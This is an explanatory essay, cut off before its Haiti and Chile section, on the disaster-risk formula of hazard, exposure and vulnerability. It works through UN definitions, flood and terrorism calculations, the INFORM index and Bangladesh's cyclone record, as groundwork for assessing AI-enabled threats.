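# Hazard, exposure and vulnerability: applying the disaster risk formula to AI threats

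## Hazard, exposure and vulnerability in disaster science

Disaster risk is the potential for death, injury and damage that a community faces over a given period. Disaster science traces this risk to a hazard that can do harm, the people and property it can reach, and the conditions that make them susceptible. A common shorthand multiplies the three: risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The formula was developed around floods, storms and earthquakes. Because nobody can prevent an earthquake, most of the practical work focused on where people build and how well they prepare. Researchers now apply the same terms to dangers that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or enables, including cyberattacks, fraud, biological attacks and the loss of control of AI systems. People create these hazards, so reducing the hazard itself is also an option. Reducing exposure and vulnerability may prevent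 most of the harm from some of these threats but not from others, and exact terms are needed to tell which are which.

### The UN definitions in one town

Disaster researchers long used their main terms loosely. *American Hazardscapes* (2001) observes that specialists treated "hazard", "risk" and "disaster" as interchangeable even though the words differ in meaning. The standard vocabulary dates from 2 February 2017, when a UN General Assembly resolution, *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2017), endorsed a glossary that government experts had drawn up.

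The United Nations glossary defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, property damage, social and economic disruption or environmental degradation. For a town on a river that sometimes floods, the hazard is the flooding, which engineers describe by its location, intensity, frequency and probability, such as a one per cent chance each year of two metres of water on the low ground. A flood on one particular night is a "hazardous event", and it becomes a disaster only if it seriously disrupts the functioning of the town.

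A hazard's origin can be natural, human or mixed. The town's floods would be "socionatural", or mixed, if farmers upstream had cleared the forest that held back the rain. A chemical spill from a factory would be a technological hazard. The glossary excludes armed conflict, along with social instability or tension that falls under international humanitarian law and national legislation, so an army blowing up the dam above the town would not count. It is less clear whether sabotage by a criminal would count, because "human activity" is broad enough to include it, but none of the examples of technological hazards, such as dam failures, transport accidents and factory explosions, involves an attacker. The experts wrote their definition mainly with accidents and nature in mind, which matters for AI because much of the danger there comes from people who intend harm.

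Exposure is the situation of people, housing, infrastructure, production capacities and other tangible human assets in hazard-prone areas. It is the easiest of the terms to measure because people and assets can be counted. In the town, 3,000 people live on the low ground, next to a school and the plant that treats the drinking water. The 9,000 residents on the hill are not exposed to the flood in this sense, but they lose their tap water when the plant floods. The glossary classes them separately as "indirectly affected". A definition based on location will always have some trouble accounting for harm caused by disrupted supplies.

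Vulnerability means the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that increase susceptibility to a hazard's impacts. Two streets in the town lie at the same height above the river. On one, the houses stand on raised foundations and the owners have cars and insurance. On the other, elderly tenants live in ground-floor flats and have neither. A flood that reaches both streets does far more harm on the second. Cardona, van Aalst and colleagues (2012) point out in *Determinants of risk*, a chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that people can be exposed without being vulnerable if they have the means to protect themselves, but nobody is vulnerable to an event that cannot reach them.

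Capacity, the positive counterpart of vulnerability, is all the strengths and resources a community has for managing risk. Coping capacity is the part it uses in adverse conditions, such as the town's siren, boats and volunteer fire brigade. Adaptive capacity, a term from climate research that has no entry in the glossary, is the ability to adjust over years and decades. The town has some if its planning office can recognize that floods are getting worse and move new housing uphill. Resilience is the ability to resist and absorb a shock, recover from it and change afterwards.

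No set of measures brings the risk to zero. If the town builds an embankment high enough for the one-per-cent flood, a larger, rarer flood will still come over the top. The United Nations calls the risk that remains "residual risk", and a community has to maintain emergency services and the means of recovery to deal with it. The glossary divides risk management into "prospective" measures, which keep new risk from arising (the town refuses permits on the low ground), "corrective" measures, which reduce existing risk (it moves the school), and "compensatory" measures, which help people bear the residual risk (it buys insurance and keeps a contingency fund).

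In the UN glossary, prevention aims to reduce exposure and vulnerability until the risk disappears. The examples include dams, embankments, land-use rules, earthquake-proof buildings and vaccination, but not stopping a hazard at its origin. The classification of dams is debatable, since an engineer could fairly argue that a dam upstream weakens the hazard itself by lowering the flood peak, while an embankment only keeps the water away from the houses. The answer depends on whether one defines the hazard as the rain, the river or the water in the street. Anyone who applies the terms to AI also has to decide what counts as the hazard, because a safeguard can sit anywhere between the making of a model and the person it harms.

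### From natural events to susceptible people

Older definitions of hazard focused on events. A 1992 UN glossary described a hazard as a threatening event, or the probability that a potentially damaging phenomenon would occur in a given time and area. By 2004 the UN's wording included human activity, and the 2017 definition begins with "process", which also covers slow changes not usually considered events.

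A larger change came when Blaikie, Cannon and colleagues (1994) argued in *At Risk* that the social, political and economic environment causes disasters as much as the natural environment does. They expressed this as a formula, disaster risk = hazard × vulnerability, which Olson, Ganapati and colleagues at Florida International University (FIU) describe as the foundation of much disaster research over the next two decades. In the flood-prone town, researchers taking this approach would study the natural event by measuring rainfall and river flow, and would also investigate why the elderly tenants live on the low ground.

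The second edition of *At Risk* (Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, 2003; imprint date 2004) sets out two models of vulnerability. The "pressure and release" model treats a disaster as the meeting of two opposing pressures, the hazard and a "progression of vulnerability" (Wisner, Cannon and colleagues). This progression is a chain that runs from remote root causes, such as who owns land and who holds power, to unsafe conditions, such as cheap flats beside the river. Since nobody can relieve the pressure from an earthquake or a storm, the release has to come from reducing vulnerability. The second model uses households' access to resources and livelihoods to explain why some suffer more than their neighbours. Martin's review of *At Risk* summed up the premise that an extreme natural event is not a "natural disaster" until it affects vulnerable people.

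The revised edition still multiplied hazard by vulnerability, but described the formula as a "pseudo-equation", a way of showing how the parts relate. The explanation included exposure, meaning the people in the hazard's path when the event happens, but the formula had no separate symbol for it.

Later versions of the formula included a separate term for exposure. UNISDR (2015), the UN's disaster office under its former name, treated disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability in its global assessment that year. Olson and colleagues also added exposure to the 1994 formula, to show more plainly what societies have put, and continue to put, in harm's way. Their version is H + Ex × V. Taken literally, the plus sign would mean that a hazard creates some risk even in a valley where nobody lives. But Olson and colleagues present risk as a function of the three factors, and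 the signs are probably best read loosely, as the 1994 authors' successors read theirs.

Separating exposure from vulnerability is useful because exposure can grow on its own. If a developer puts 500 solid, well-insured houses on the town's low ground, the residents are no more susceptible than anyone else, but the possible loss is larger. With a formula that has only hazard and vulnerability, planners have to count that growth as vulnerability and may miss it. Exposure and vulnerability also need different remedies. Zoning can restrict new houses on the low ground, but it does nothing for the tenants who already live by the river.

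### The Sendai Framework and the missing equation

The 2017 glossary was written to support the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030, the agreement that guides the disaster work of UN member states. Governments adopted the framework in March 2015 at a world conference in Sendai, Japan, and the General Assembly endorsed it that June. It is voluntary. It aims to substantially reduce disaster losses in lives, health, and economic and cultural assets, and governments report their progress against seven global targets. They need common definitions to do this, because national loss figures are hard to compare if each country counts different things.

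The Framework has four priorities:

1. Understanding disaster risk. For the town, that means a flood map and a record of who lives where.
2. Strengthening disaster risk governance. Some authority must be able to refuse a building permit and make the refusal stick.
3. Investing in disaster risk reduction for resilience, which pays for the embankment and the raised foundations.
4. Enhancing preparedness for response, and "building back better" afterwards, so that the town does not rebuild the same ground-floor flats in the same place.

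The Sendai Framework has a wider scope than its predecessor, the Hyogo Framework of 2005–2015. Hyogo covered natural hazards and related environmental and technological hazards, while Sendai covers disasters from natural or man-made hazards, as well as related environmental, technological and biological hazards. An accident at a factory therefore counts even if no flood or other natural hazard caused it. This wider scope provides some basis for describing AI threats in the same vocabulary, although the drafters were thinking of industrial accidents and epidemics.

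Each state has the primary responsibility for preventing and reducing disaster risk. *What is the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction?*, a summary by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), says that states should share this responsibility with local government, the private sector and others. This arrangement makes sense for floods, because public authorities control land use, building codes and emergency services. It works less well when a private company creates the hazard and can change it faster than any ministry could.

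The Framework contains no equation, although writers often credit it with the formula. Its first priority calls for policy based on an understanding of risk in all its dimensions, which it lists as vulnerability, capacity, exposure of persons and assets, hazard characteristics and the environment, without saying that they should be multiplied. The official definition, in UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), describes the potential loss as "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". That function could be a product, but the definition does not specify its form.

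*Disaster risk*, an explanatory page on UNDRR's PreventionWeb site, gives the formula for disaster risk as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability. The formula omits capacity, though the page tells readers to consider it too. PreventionWeb's *Exposure* adds that a hazard in an area with no exposure brings no risk. The General Assembly endorsed the four dimensions, but the three-factor product is a teaching device built on them. This doesn't make the formula wrong, but nobody can defend a particular calculation, for AI or for anything else, by citing what governments agreed.

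The Framework's goal still favors reducing exposure and vulnerability over reducing hazards themselves. It covers measures that prevent and reduce "hazard exposure and vulnerability to disaster" and that increase preparedness, but not measures that make hazards rarer or weaker. That omission doesn't matter for earthquakes, but it could matter a good deal for a hazard that somebody manufactures. The Framework's authority on natural disasters is no evidence that the same preference suits AI.

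### The same words in other fields

People who work on AI policy, computer security and public health also use these words, but with other meanings. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an AI incident, meaning actual harm. This is closer to a near miss than to a source of danger. In the town, an OECD hazard would be the night when the river rose to the top of the embankment and stopped. In disaster science, the hazard is the river's tendency to flood, which exists on dry days too. A count of "AI hazards" in the OECD's sense is therefore a count of occasions and does not directly measure the first factor in the formula.

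"Vulnerability" causes the most confusion. To a security engineer, a vulnerability is a specific weakness in a system that an attacker could exploit, very often a mistake in code, and a patch can remove it. A plainer name for this is "software flaw." In disaster science, vulnerability is a condition of whoever could be harmed, and no single repair removes it. If the town's hospital runs a program with a software flaw, its vulnerability to a cyberattack includes that flaw, but also its lack of backups and paper records and the hour's journey to the next hospital. An attack can therefore harm patients much more at one hospital than at another with the same flaw.

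"Exposure" has a different meaning in the study of chemical and biological dangers. One of the definitions on *Exposure*, a reference page from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes it as the process by which a hazardous substance becomes available for a person to breathe in, swallow or absorb. A doctor who calls a patient exposed means that contact has already happened, while a disaster planner uses the word for everyone the pathogen could reach. The page also lists a definition from the RESIN research project that includes livelihoods, ecosystems and social or cultural assets, whereas the UN's definition is restricted to tangible things.

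"Mitigation" has different meanings in disaster work and climate policy. In disaster work, it means lessening the adverse impacts of a hazardous event. The UN glossary notes that in climate policy, it means cutting the greenhouse gas emissions that cause climate change.

Risk has a second standard definition. The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines it by combining how likely harm is with how severe it would be. PreventionWeb describes a matrix in which disaster planners score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The two definitions of risk are compatible but serve different purposes. If the town's flood scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, the resulting 12 helps the mayor rank it against a fire or a chemical spill. But to decide whether to strengthen the embankment, move the school or find the tenants somewhere else to live, she has to break the risk into hazard,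 exposure and vulnerability and see which of them she can change.

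## What the risk formula calculates and what it assumes

The three-factor formula can tell the mayor how much a given measure would lower the risk, provided she can express every factor in suitable units. Take a larger town downstream. In any year it has a one per cent chance of a serious flood, 10,000 people live in the flood zone, and such a flood would kill two per cent of them:

0.01 floods a year × 10,000 people × 0.02 deaths per person = 2 deaths a year

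Hazard is the frequency of serious floods, exposure is the number of people the water reaches, and vulnerability is the share of those people who die. The result is an average over a very long time. In 99 years out of 100 there is no serious flood and nobody dies, and in the remaining year a flood kills 200 people.

UNDRR's *Risk*, a chapter of its 2019 global assessment, points out that people use "risk" to mean both the probability of harm and the expected size of the loss. In this town the first is one per cent and the second is two deaths a year. The formula calculates the second, so it gives the same result for this town, which could lose 200 people in one night, as for a town that loses two people every year. Most mayors would see these as different risks. The 2019 assessment put less emphasis on the customary average annual losses, partly because single figures hid too much.

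Halving any one factor halves the result. The town can build a reservoir upstream that cuts the yearly chance to 0.5 per cent, move 5,000 people out of the zone, or install sirens and shelters that cut the death rate to one per cent. Each option leaves one expected death a year, so the choice depends on cost. If the sirens and shelters cost 5 million, the reservoir 60 million and the relocation 500 million, the town should start with the sirens and shelters.

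It also depends on how low each factor can go. Some residents will be asleep, ill or unwilling to leave, and if the death rate cannot fall below 0.5 per cent, sirens alone cannot bring the expected toll below 0.5 deaths a year. Exposure can fall to zero, at least in principle. The largest known tsunami struck Lituya Bay in Alaska in 1958 and, according to UNDRR, did relatively little damage because the area had little to damage. People cannot reduce the hazard from earthquakes, but they can reduce a hazard they create themselves.

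Because the formula multiplies its terms, the benefit of each measure also depends on which others are in place. The reservoir prevents one death a year without sirens but only half a death a year with them, and it costs 60 million either way. A planner who assesses each measure separately and adds up the deaths prevented will overestimate how many the measures prevent together.

### Floods of every size

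A river produces floods of many sizes, and a deeper flood reaches more people and kills a larger share of them. The fuller form of the calculation works out the loss for each size and adds the results. In symbols, risk = Σ pᵢ × Eᵢ × Vᵢ, where p is the yearly chance of flood i, E the number of people it reaches and V their death rate. With two more floods, the town looks like this:

| Flood | Chance per year | People reached | Death rate | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
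|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Serious | 1% | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 2 |
| Extreme | 0.1% | 30,000 | 10% | 3,000 | 3 |

The total is 5.2 deaths a year, and 3 of those come from a flood that most residents will never see. An embankment that holds back the small and the serious flood would prevent the other 2.2.

The Global Facility for Disaster Reduction and Recovery (GFDRR), a partnership managed by the World Bank, uses this method in its risk assessments. GFDRR's *Impact and risk* calls the total the "expected annual impact". When analysts cannot reliably estimate damage from water depth, they leave out vulnerability and count only the people a flood would reach. This can give a misleading ranking of the floods. In this town, the small flood reaches 200 people in an average year, the serious one 100 and the extreme one 30, which is the reverse of their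 ranking by deaths.

Real floods also come in sizes between the three in the table. GFDRR therefore draws a curve of how often losses exceed each level and estimates the area under it twice, once with rectangles that fit below the curve and once with rectangles that rise above it, then averages the two results. This method is very rough with only three points, and adding scenarios narrows the gap between the two estimates. If no flood is deadlier than the extreme one, the lower estimate for this town is about 5 deaths a year and the upper is 48, because the table doesn't show whether a 500-year flood kills 250 people or 2,900.

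Even good assessments remain uncertain. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), by a committee of the US national academies, notes that 50 to 100 years of river records are not enough to estimate a thousand-year flood confidently, and that uncertainty by a factor of three to ten is common in mature fields. The committee still rated the US government's flood, earthquake and hurricane models as near the state of the art. Engineers have had a long time to test such models, since the multiplicative approach dates back to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames.

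### When "×" means "interacts with"

Most people who write the formula never put numbers in it. The World Bank, in its method for counting people at high risk from climate-related hazards, describes risks as the result of "interactions" between the hazard and the population's exposure and vulnerability. Read this way, the multiplication sign means only that there is no risk unless there is a hazard and someone in its path, and that each factor matters more where the others are large. Both claims are plausible for almost any danger, including those from AI.

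Treating the risk formula as literal multiplication assumes much more than that hazard, exposure and vulnerability interact. Each factor must be measured in real units, changing one must leave the others unchanged, and the loss must be strictly proportional to each, so that halving a factor halves the loss. Evidence that the three interact is therefore not enough to conclude that a 50 per cent cut in vulnerability will prevent half the harm.

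### The INFORM Risk Index

Some well-known risk figures lie between these two readings. The INFORM Risk Index, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre develops with UN agencies and donors, scores 191 countries from 0 to 10 on their risk of a humanitarian crisis. In this year's edition, the Philippines scored 5.3, in the "medium" class (BusinessWorld, *Philippines lands 46th in crisis preparedness rankings*, 2026).

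The Joint Research Centre's *INFORM Risk Methodology* starts from hazard × exposure × vulnerability and regroups the factors into three "dimensions". Hazard and exposure form one, the vulnerability of households and social groups another, and lack of coping capacity, which covers institutions and infrastructure, the third. The index is their geometric mean:

Risk = (hazard and exposure)^⅓ × (vulnerability)^⅓ × (lack of coping capacity)^⅓

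A country with scores of 8, 4 and 2 has an index of 4, the cube root of their product, 64. Taking the cube root keeps the index on a scale from 0 to 10 without changing the ranking, but it also makes the index fall by a smaller proportion than the score that was reduced. If the country halves its first score from 8 to 4, the index falls by 21 per cent, to about 3.2, whereas the same step in the flood calculation would have halved the loss.

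The larger difficulty is that the scores rely on proxies. *Index for Risk Management INFORM Concept and Methodology Report* (Marin-Ferrer, Vernaccini and Poljansek, 2017) explains that the index uses them wherever probabilities are unavailable. Mobile phone subscriptions, adult literacy and road density all count towards the coping capacity score. These are sensible indicators, but there is no known way to convert a point of road density into lives saved.

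The developers then take logarithms of many head counts so that a few huge countries don't dominate the results. On an illustrative log scale from one person to ten million, 10,000 exposed people score 5.7 and a million score 8.6, so a hundredfold difference in exposure becomes a 1.5-fold difference in score. They also rescale each indicator to a score from 0 to 10 between a fixed minimum and maximum. In 2017 the limits for measles vaccination were 60 and 99 per cent, so a fall in coverage from 99 to 60 per cent raised the score from 0 to 10. With a lower limit of 20 per cent, the same fall would have raised it only to about 5, although just as many children would have been at risk.

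Even the direction of the scale affects the result. *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024) describes how the index's developers reverse indicators before taking a geometric mean and then reverse the answer, so that the average leans towards the worse score. Scores of 2 and 8 have a geometric mean of 4. Reversed, they become 8 and 2, the mean is again 4, and reversing that gives 6. The developers had good reason to prefer the 6, but an expected number of deaths could not depend on the direction of the scale.

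INFORM is still a reasonable index for its purpose, which is to identify countries that may need international help. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek found that its scores and risk classes held up when they varied the weights, the averaging formula and the treatment of missing data. An aid agency can use it to decide where to look first, but a government can't use it to work out how many lives a new warning system would save. Marin-Ferrer and colleagues also acknowledge that the method ignores interactions among the dimensions. For example, a disaster programme may raise coping capacity and lower exposure at once. Multiplying scores for AI threats has the same limits. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores from tests of AI models are inputs to a risk calculation and aren't expressed in units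 of harm.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Terrorism analysts use a similar formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Threat replaces hazard, consequence covers whatever is exposed, and vulnerability is defined more narrowly than in the UN glossary. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built several of its methods on this formula.

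Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that the formula could misdirect the spending it was meant to guide. One of his objections is that it ignores correlation between its inputs. Suppose a depot has guards on half the days of the year. An attack always fails on guarded days and succeeds 80 per cent of the time on the others, so vulnerability averages 40 per cent. With one attack a year and a loss of 100 from each success, the formula gives an expected loss of 1 × 0.4 × 100 = 40. But an attacker who watches the depot comes only on unguarded days, so the true expected loss is 80, even though every input was a correct average.

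An analyst can correct this error by estimating how likely an attack is to succeed on the days when attackers come. The flood calculation did the equivalent by using the death rate among the people in the water rather than the rate for the whole town. Published AI risk estimates often skip this step. Touzet and colleagues found that they tended to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of different events.

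Feedback is harder to correct for. If the depot's manager reads the analysis and moves the guards to other days, the attacker changes days too, and the conditioned figure is out of date. The National Research Council committee treated this as the decisive difference. It accepted that analysts could in principle estimate probabilities that capture the dependencies and still multiply them, but it saw no similarly simple way to represent how a choice about one factor changes the others. It concluded that the product is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, although the three terms remain useful for breaking the problem into parts. The committee kept the terms in its recommendations, on condition that analysts appreciate how complex each one becomes when the danger is a terrorist.

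The committee quotes Rasmussen, who had worked on nuclear reactor safety and had already warned in 1976 that a method built for random failures would not carry over to deliberate human action. A pump is no more likely to fail at random on the day its backup is under repair, but a saboteur might well choose that day.

In practice, DHS had more basic problems with the numbers. For some grants, the agency responsible set vulnerability at 1 for every applicant because it had no time to assess them, and gave threat a weight of only 20 per cent. The committee concluded that the formula then did little more than count people. Officials also presented hypothetical security improvements in Chicago that raised an index from 52.48 to 68.78, and described the change as a 31.06 per cent decrease in vulnerability. The committee could not tell what had fallen by 31.06 per cent. It added that if each figure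 were off by 20 per cent, the true values could be 63 before and 55 after, which would mean the improvements had increased vulnerability.

### An attacker who can switch

The feedback problem would remain even with perfect data. For example, suppose we know that one attack a year targets either site A or site B with equal probability, succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and causes a loss of 100 when it succeeds. Each site contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40, so the expected loss is 80 a year.

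The defender now fits locks and cameras at A that cut the chance of success there to 20 per cent. Site A contributes 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 and B still contributes 40, so the loss falls from 80 to 50 if the attacker still chooses between the sites by coin toss. An adaptive attacker, one who changes target or method in response to defences, sees the cameras and goes to B every time. The loss is then 1 × 0.8 × 100 = 80, the same as before. It falls to 20 only when both sites have the new protection.

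| Defence | Loss if the attacker chooses at random | Loss if the attacker switches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| Strong protection at A only | 50 | 80 |
| Moderate protection at both | 50 | 50 |
| Strong protection at both | 20 | 20 |

The third row assumes that the effort spent on A could instead be shared across the sites, lowering an attack's chance of success to 50 per cent at each. Sharing makes no difference against a random attacker, but it reduces the loss by 30 a year against an adaptive one, because the loss then depends on the weakest site rather than the average. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect should therefore share the effort.

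The locks may look like a good investment to the owner of A, because A's loss falls from 40 to zero once the attacker moves to B. But the loss at B doubles from 40 to 80. A survey of protected sites alone would show the reduction at A but not the increase at B.

Complete switching is an extreme case, because an attacker has to notice the defence, be able to reach B and want what is there. If a fraction *s* of the attacks meant for A moves to B, the loss is 50 + 30*s*. When half of them move, the loss is 65 and the defender keeps half of the expected saving. Any fraction below 1 leaves some gain. The formula does not determine *s*, which has to be estimated from evidence about the given threat. A reaction does not always hurt the defender, since some attackers will give up altogether.

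People can also react to protection against natural hazards, for example by building more houses behind a new embankment, but nobody directs the river toward a town without one. In the two-site example, the defender's decision shifts the hazard itself from one site to the other.

### What defenders can do about it

The simplest response is to protect the alternatives as well as the first target. They don't all need equal protection, because a switch does damage only if the other targets are worth attacking. If a successful attack on B causes a loss of 30 instead of 100, an attacker who wants to do the most harm starts with A, where the expected loss is 80. Protecting A lowers its expected loss to 20, so he switches to B, where the expected loss is 24. The defender has still reduced the expected loss by 56.

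A US programme for securing chemical plants followed roughly this logic. DHS identified more than 29,000 facilities with large stocks of dangerous chemicals and selected about 6,400 for regulation, mainly by how many casualties an attack could cause. If the screening was right, an attacker who switched to one of the other facilities would find a less deadly target. The committee could not establish how DHS had used threat and vulnerability in the ranking, so this account may be too generous to DHS.

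Defenders can also make attacks more expensive. Suppose the attacker values a success at 100 and has to spend 30 on each attempt. Before subtracting that expense, he can expect to gain 80 from attacking an unprotected site and 20 from attacking a protected one. If both sites are protected, a rational attacker does not attack and the loss is zero, but the product formula still gives 20 because it assumes a fixed rate of one attack a year. If an attempt cost him more than 80, he would not attack even an unprotected site. Raising the attacker's costs reduces the hazard by making attacks rarer.

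Some measures work whichever target the attacker picks. If spare equipment and a rehearsed recovery plan halve the loss from a successful attack at both sites, the expected loss falls from 80 to 40, and switching targets doesn't help him. The committee favoured this kind of planning for long-term investment. It recommended modelling whole networks, such as power grids or water supplies, to estimate how well they would keep working after any disruption, whether from an attack, a storm or an accident. Recovery plans are still limited because they can't reverse deaths.

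The remaining reply is to put the attacker's choice into the calculation. Cox proposed two-level models, in which the defender lists the possible defences, works out the attacker's best response to each, and picks the defence that leaves the smallest loss. For the two sites, protecting A alone leaves a loss of 80, protecting B alone also leaves 80, and protecting both leaves 20, so buying locks for only one site is never the best choice under the model. The method is practical enough for teaching. Students on one course at the US Naval Postgraduate School used network models of this general kind in more than 100 studies of power lines, railways, fuel supplies and other systems.

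Such a model requires information about what the attacker wants, can see and can do. DHS relied for much of this on whichever terrorism experts were available. Its consequence figures also left out the symbolic value of a monument, which an attacker may care about. A defender can allow for some of this ignorance by assuming a well-informed opponent who wants to do the most harm. This gives a pessimistic estimate for the targets on the list, but it doesn't account for targets or methods that nobody listed. The committee called the modeling of new and emerging threats a large unsolved question, and it gets harder when attackers acquire tools that let them try things they could not do before.

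## What lower exposure and vulnerability achieved against natural hazards

Natural hazards offer the best conditions for reducing exposure and vulnerability while leaving the hazard alone, because no attacker is adapting to the defenses. The usual example of success is Bangladesh, a low-lying, crowded country at the head of the Bay of Bengal.

### Bangladesh's cyclones from 1970 to 2024

In November 1970, a cyclone pushed the sea over the coast of what was then East Pakistan and killed 300,000 to 500,000 people. Cyclones of similar or greater strength struck in 1991, 1997 and 2007. The table combines records compiled in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* (Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, 2012) with official tolls that the journalist Chowdhury (2026) gives in *Bay of Bengal's October cyclones grow 'less frequent, more intense'*. The 2024 figures come from ReliefWeb, the UN's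 humanitarian information service.

| Cyclone | Top wind (km/h) | Deaths, Haque and colleagues | Deaths, official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 (Bhola) | 223 | 500,300 | about 300,000 |
| 1991 (Gorky) | 225 | 138,958 | more than 138,000 |
| 1997 | 225 | 410 | – |
| 2007 (Sidr) | 250 | 4,234 | 3,363 |
| 2009 (Aila) | 95 | 197 | 190 |
| 2024 (Remal) | 111 | – | 16 |

By either count, Sidr killed about one per cent as many people as the 1970 storm, even though its winds were stronger. Haque and colleagues correctly call this a decline of more than a hundredfold, but they start from the deadliest cyclone in their list. Three storms of the 1960s with winds of 203 to 210 km/h each killed between 8,000 and 20,000 people, roughly two to five times as many as Sidr. The death rate fell further than the death toll, because the country's population had about tripled in the meantime.

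Wind speed is also a poor measure of the hazard, since the storm surge causes many of the deaths. Storms with winds of 162 km/h killed 50 people in 1974 and 9,590 in 1988. Part of the difference in deaths between the 1991 and 2007 storms may come from how long the surge lasted and where and when each storm came ashore.

Preparation changed a great deal. In 1970 the country had 42 cyclone shelters, according to the British charity RedR UK. That year the Bangladesh Red Crescent launched a programme to pass warnings to coastal villages and organise volunteers, yet the 1991 storm still killed almost 139,000 people. Flooding had left only two of every five shelters usable, which limited how much warnings could help families with nowhere else safe to go.

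By the time Cyclone Sidr struck, Bangladesh had 1,500 shelters, each with room for up to 5,000 people, and the government evacuated coastal communities before the storm arrived. Most coastal residents had no radio or television, so volunteers spread warnings by megaphone. The country had also built about 4,000 km of embankments since 1960 and replanted some 1,200 square kilometres of mangrove forest, which shelters the land behind it. The government began building another 2,000 shelters after Sidr, and RedR UK puts the total by 2021 at more than 12,000.

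It is unclear how many lives each measure saved. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that there was no scientific evidence on the precise effect of shelters, embankments or awareness campaigns, but say these appear to have saved millions of lives. That is probably too high, because even if the strong storms of 1994, 1997 and 2007 would each have killed as many people as the 1970 storm without these measures, the total would be 1.5 million deaths. Some of the improvement also came from better basic education, health care and sanitation, and from falling poverty, according to PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015).

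The case for preparation looks stronger when Sidr is compared with Cyclone Nargis, which struck Myanmar six months later with winds above 200 km/h and left more than 140,000 people dead or presumed dead. International forecasters had warned of Nargis several days ahead, but the authorities passed the warning on poorly and evacuated people late. The two storms hit different coasts, so the comparison is not controlled, but Nargis's death toll was more than thirty times Sidr's, and the weather is unlikely to explain all of that difference.

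Remal, in May 2024, was much weaker than Sidr. About 807,000 people went to 9,424 shelters, and the cyclone killed 16 people. Aila had slightly lower winds and killed more than ten times as many, so the coast probably became safer between 2009 and 2024 as well. But Remal is weak evidence of how well the shelters would protect people from another cyclone as strong as Sidr. Cyclone Akvan made landfall in India in November 2026 and reached Bangladesh as rain, so it did not test the shelters either (NewsNext, *Persistent rain disrupts life across Bangladesh*, 2026).

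Property fared worse than people because an evacuation moves residents but leaves their homes in the path of the storm. Remal damaged more than 173,000 houses. Dialogue Earth's *How Bangladesh is beating the odds on climate disaster deaths* describes storm damage as a continuing problem that contributes to migration from the coast to the cities.

Bangladesh's preparation for cyclones has also done less against other hazards. Rain, landslides and floodwater from upstream killed at least 44 people in July 2026, and lightning killed 14 in one day that April. *Lightning, landslides and extreme rainfall test Bangladesh's disaster preparedness* (Chowdhury, 2026) cites a government meteorologist who warns that lightning and landslides can strike with little notice. A system that relies on days of warning is of limited use against them.

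### Falling death rates worldwide

Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, looked for a similar pattern worldwide. They took 16,412 floods, storms, heatwaves, droughts and cold spells between 1980 and 2016 from a database that the reinsurer Munich Re maintains. The database gives a central point for each event but not the area affected, so they drew a circle around the point and counted the people inside it on a population map for that year. For river and coastal floods, they counted only people on the flood plain.

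Formetta and Feyen measured vulnerability by the mortality rate, the share of exposed people who died, as in the flood calculation. They calculated economic losses in the same way, as a share of the GDP inside the circle, and repeated everything with radii of 50, 100, 200 and 400 km.

Between 1980–1989 and 2007–2016, the average mortality rate fell by a factor of about 6.5 and the loss rate by a factor of nearly five. Most of the improvement came early in the period. Poorer countries improved faster than richer ones, but their mortality rate at the end was still 4.4 times as high. Heatwaves were an exception. Recorded mortality from them was higher in richer countries, probably because poorer countries don't record many of these deaths.

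The yearly number of deaths rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. More people lived in the path of the hazards, and Formetta and Feyen conclude that better protection offset the effect of that growth.

The choice of radius hardly affects the downward trend, but two other weaknesses could. The rates don't account for how strong each event was, so a run of weaker storms would look like a fall in vulnerability. Better reporting could have the same effect. The database gained about 17 more events a year as time went on, and some of these may be small events that earlier record-keepers would have missed. Formetta and Feyen used yearly medians, which such events could lower. Suppose the records for 1980 contain three storms with rates of 2, 6 and 10 deaths per 10,000, and the records for 2010 contain three storms with the same rates plus four small ones with a rate of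 1. The median falls from 6 to 1, although nobody is any safer. The second database that Formetta and Feyen checked against has similar gaps.

Other work supports the direction of the trend more than its size. *Declining vulnerability to river floods and the global benefits of adaptation* (Jongman, Winsemius and colleagues, 2015) had already reported this decline for river floods. But it put flood mortality in poor countries at 17 times the rate in rich ones, while Formetta and Feyen put it at 1.5 times. The two studies used different income groups and periods, which explains part of the gap.

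The World Meteorological Organization found that deaths from weather and climate disasters fell almost threefold from 1970 to 2019, a figure Our World in Data cites in *The world has become more resilient to disasters*. The great Bangladesh cyclone struck in 1970, the first year of that period, and must account for some of the fall. Hill, Gorgulu and colleagues (2025) estimated in *One-fifth of the world's population at high risk from climate-related hazards* how many people are both exposed and vulnerable. Their headline figure describes present risk, so it isn't evidence for or against the trend.

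### Haiti and Chile in 2010

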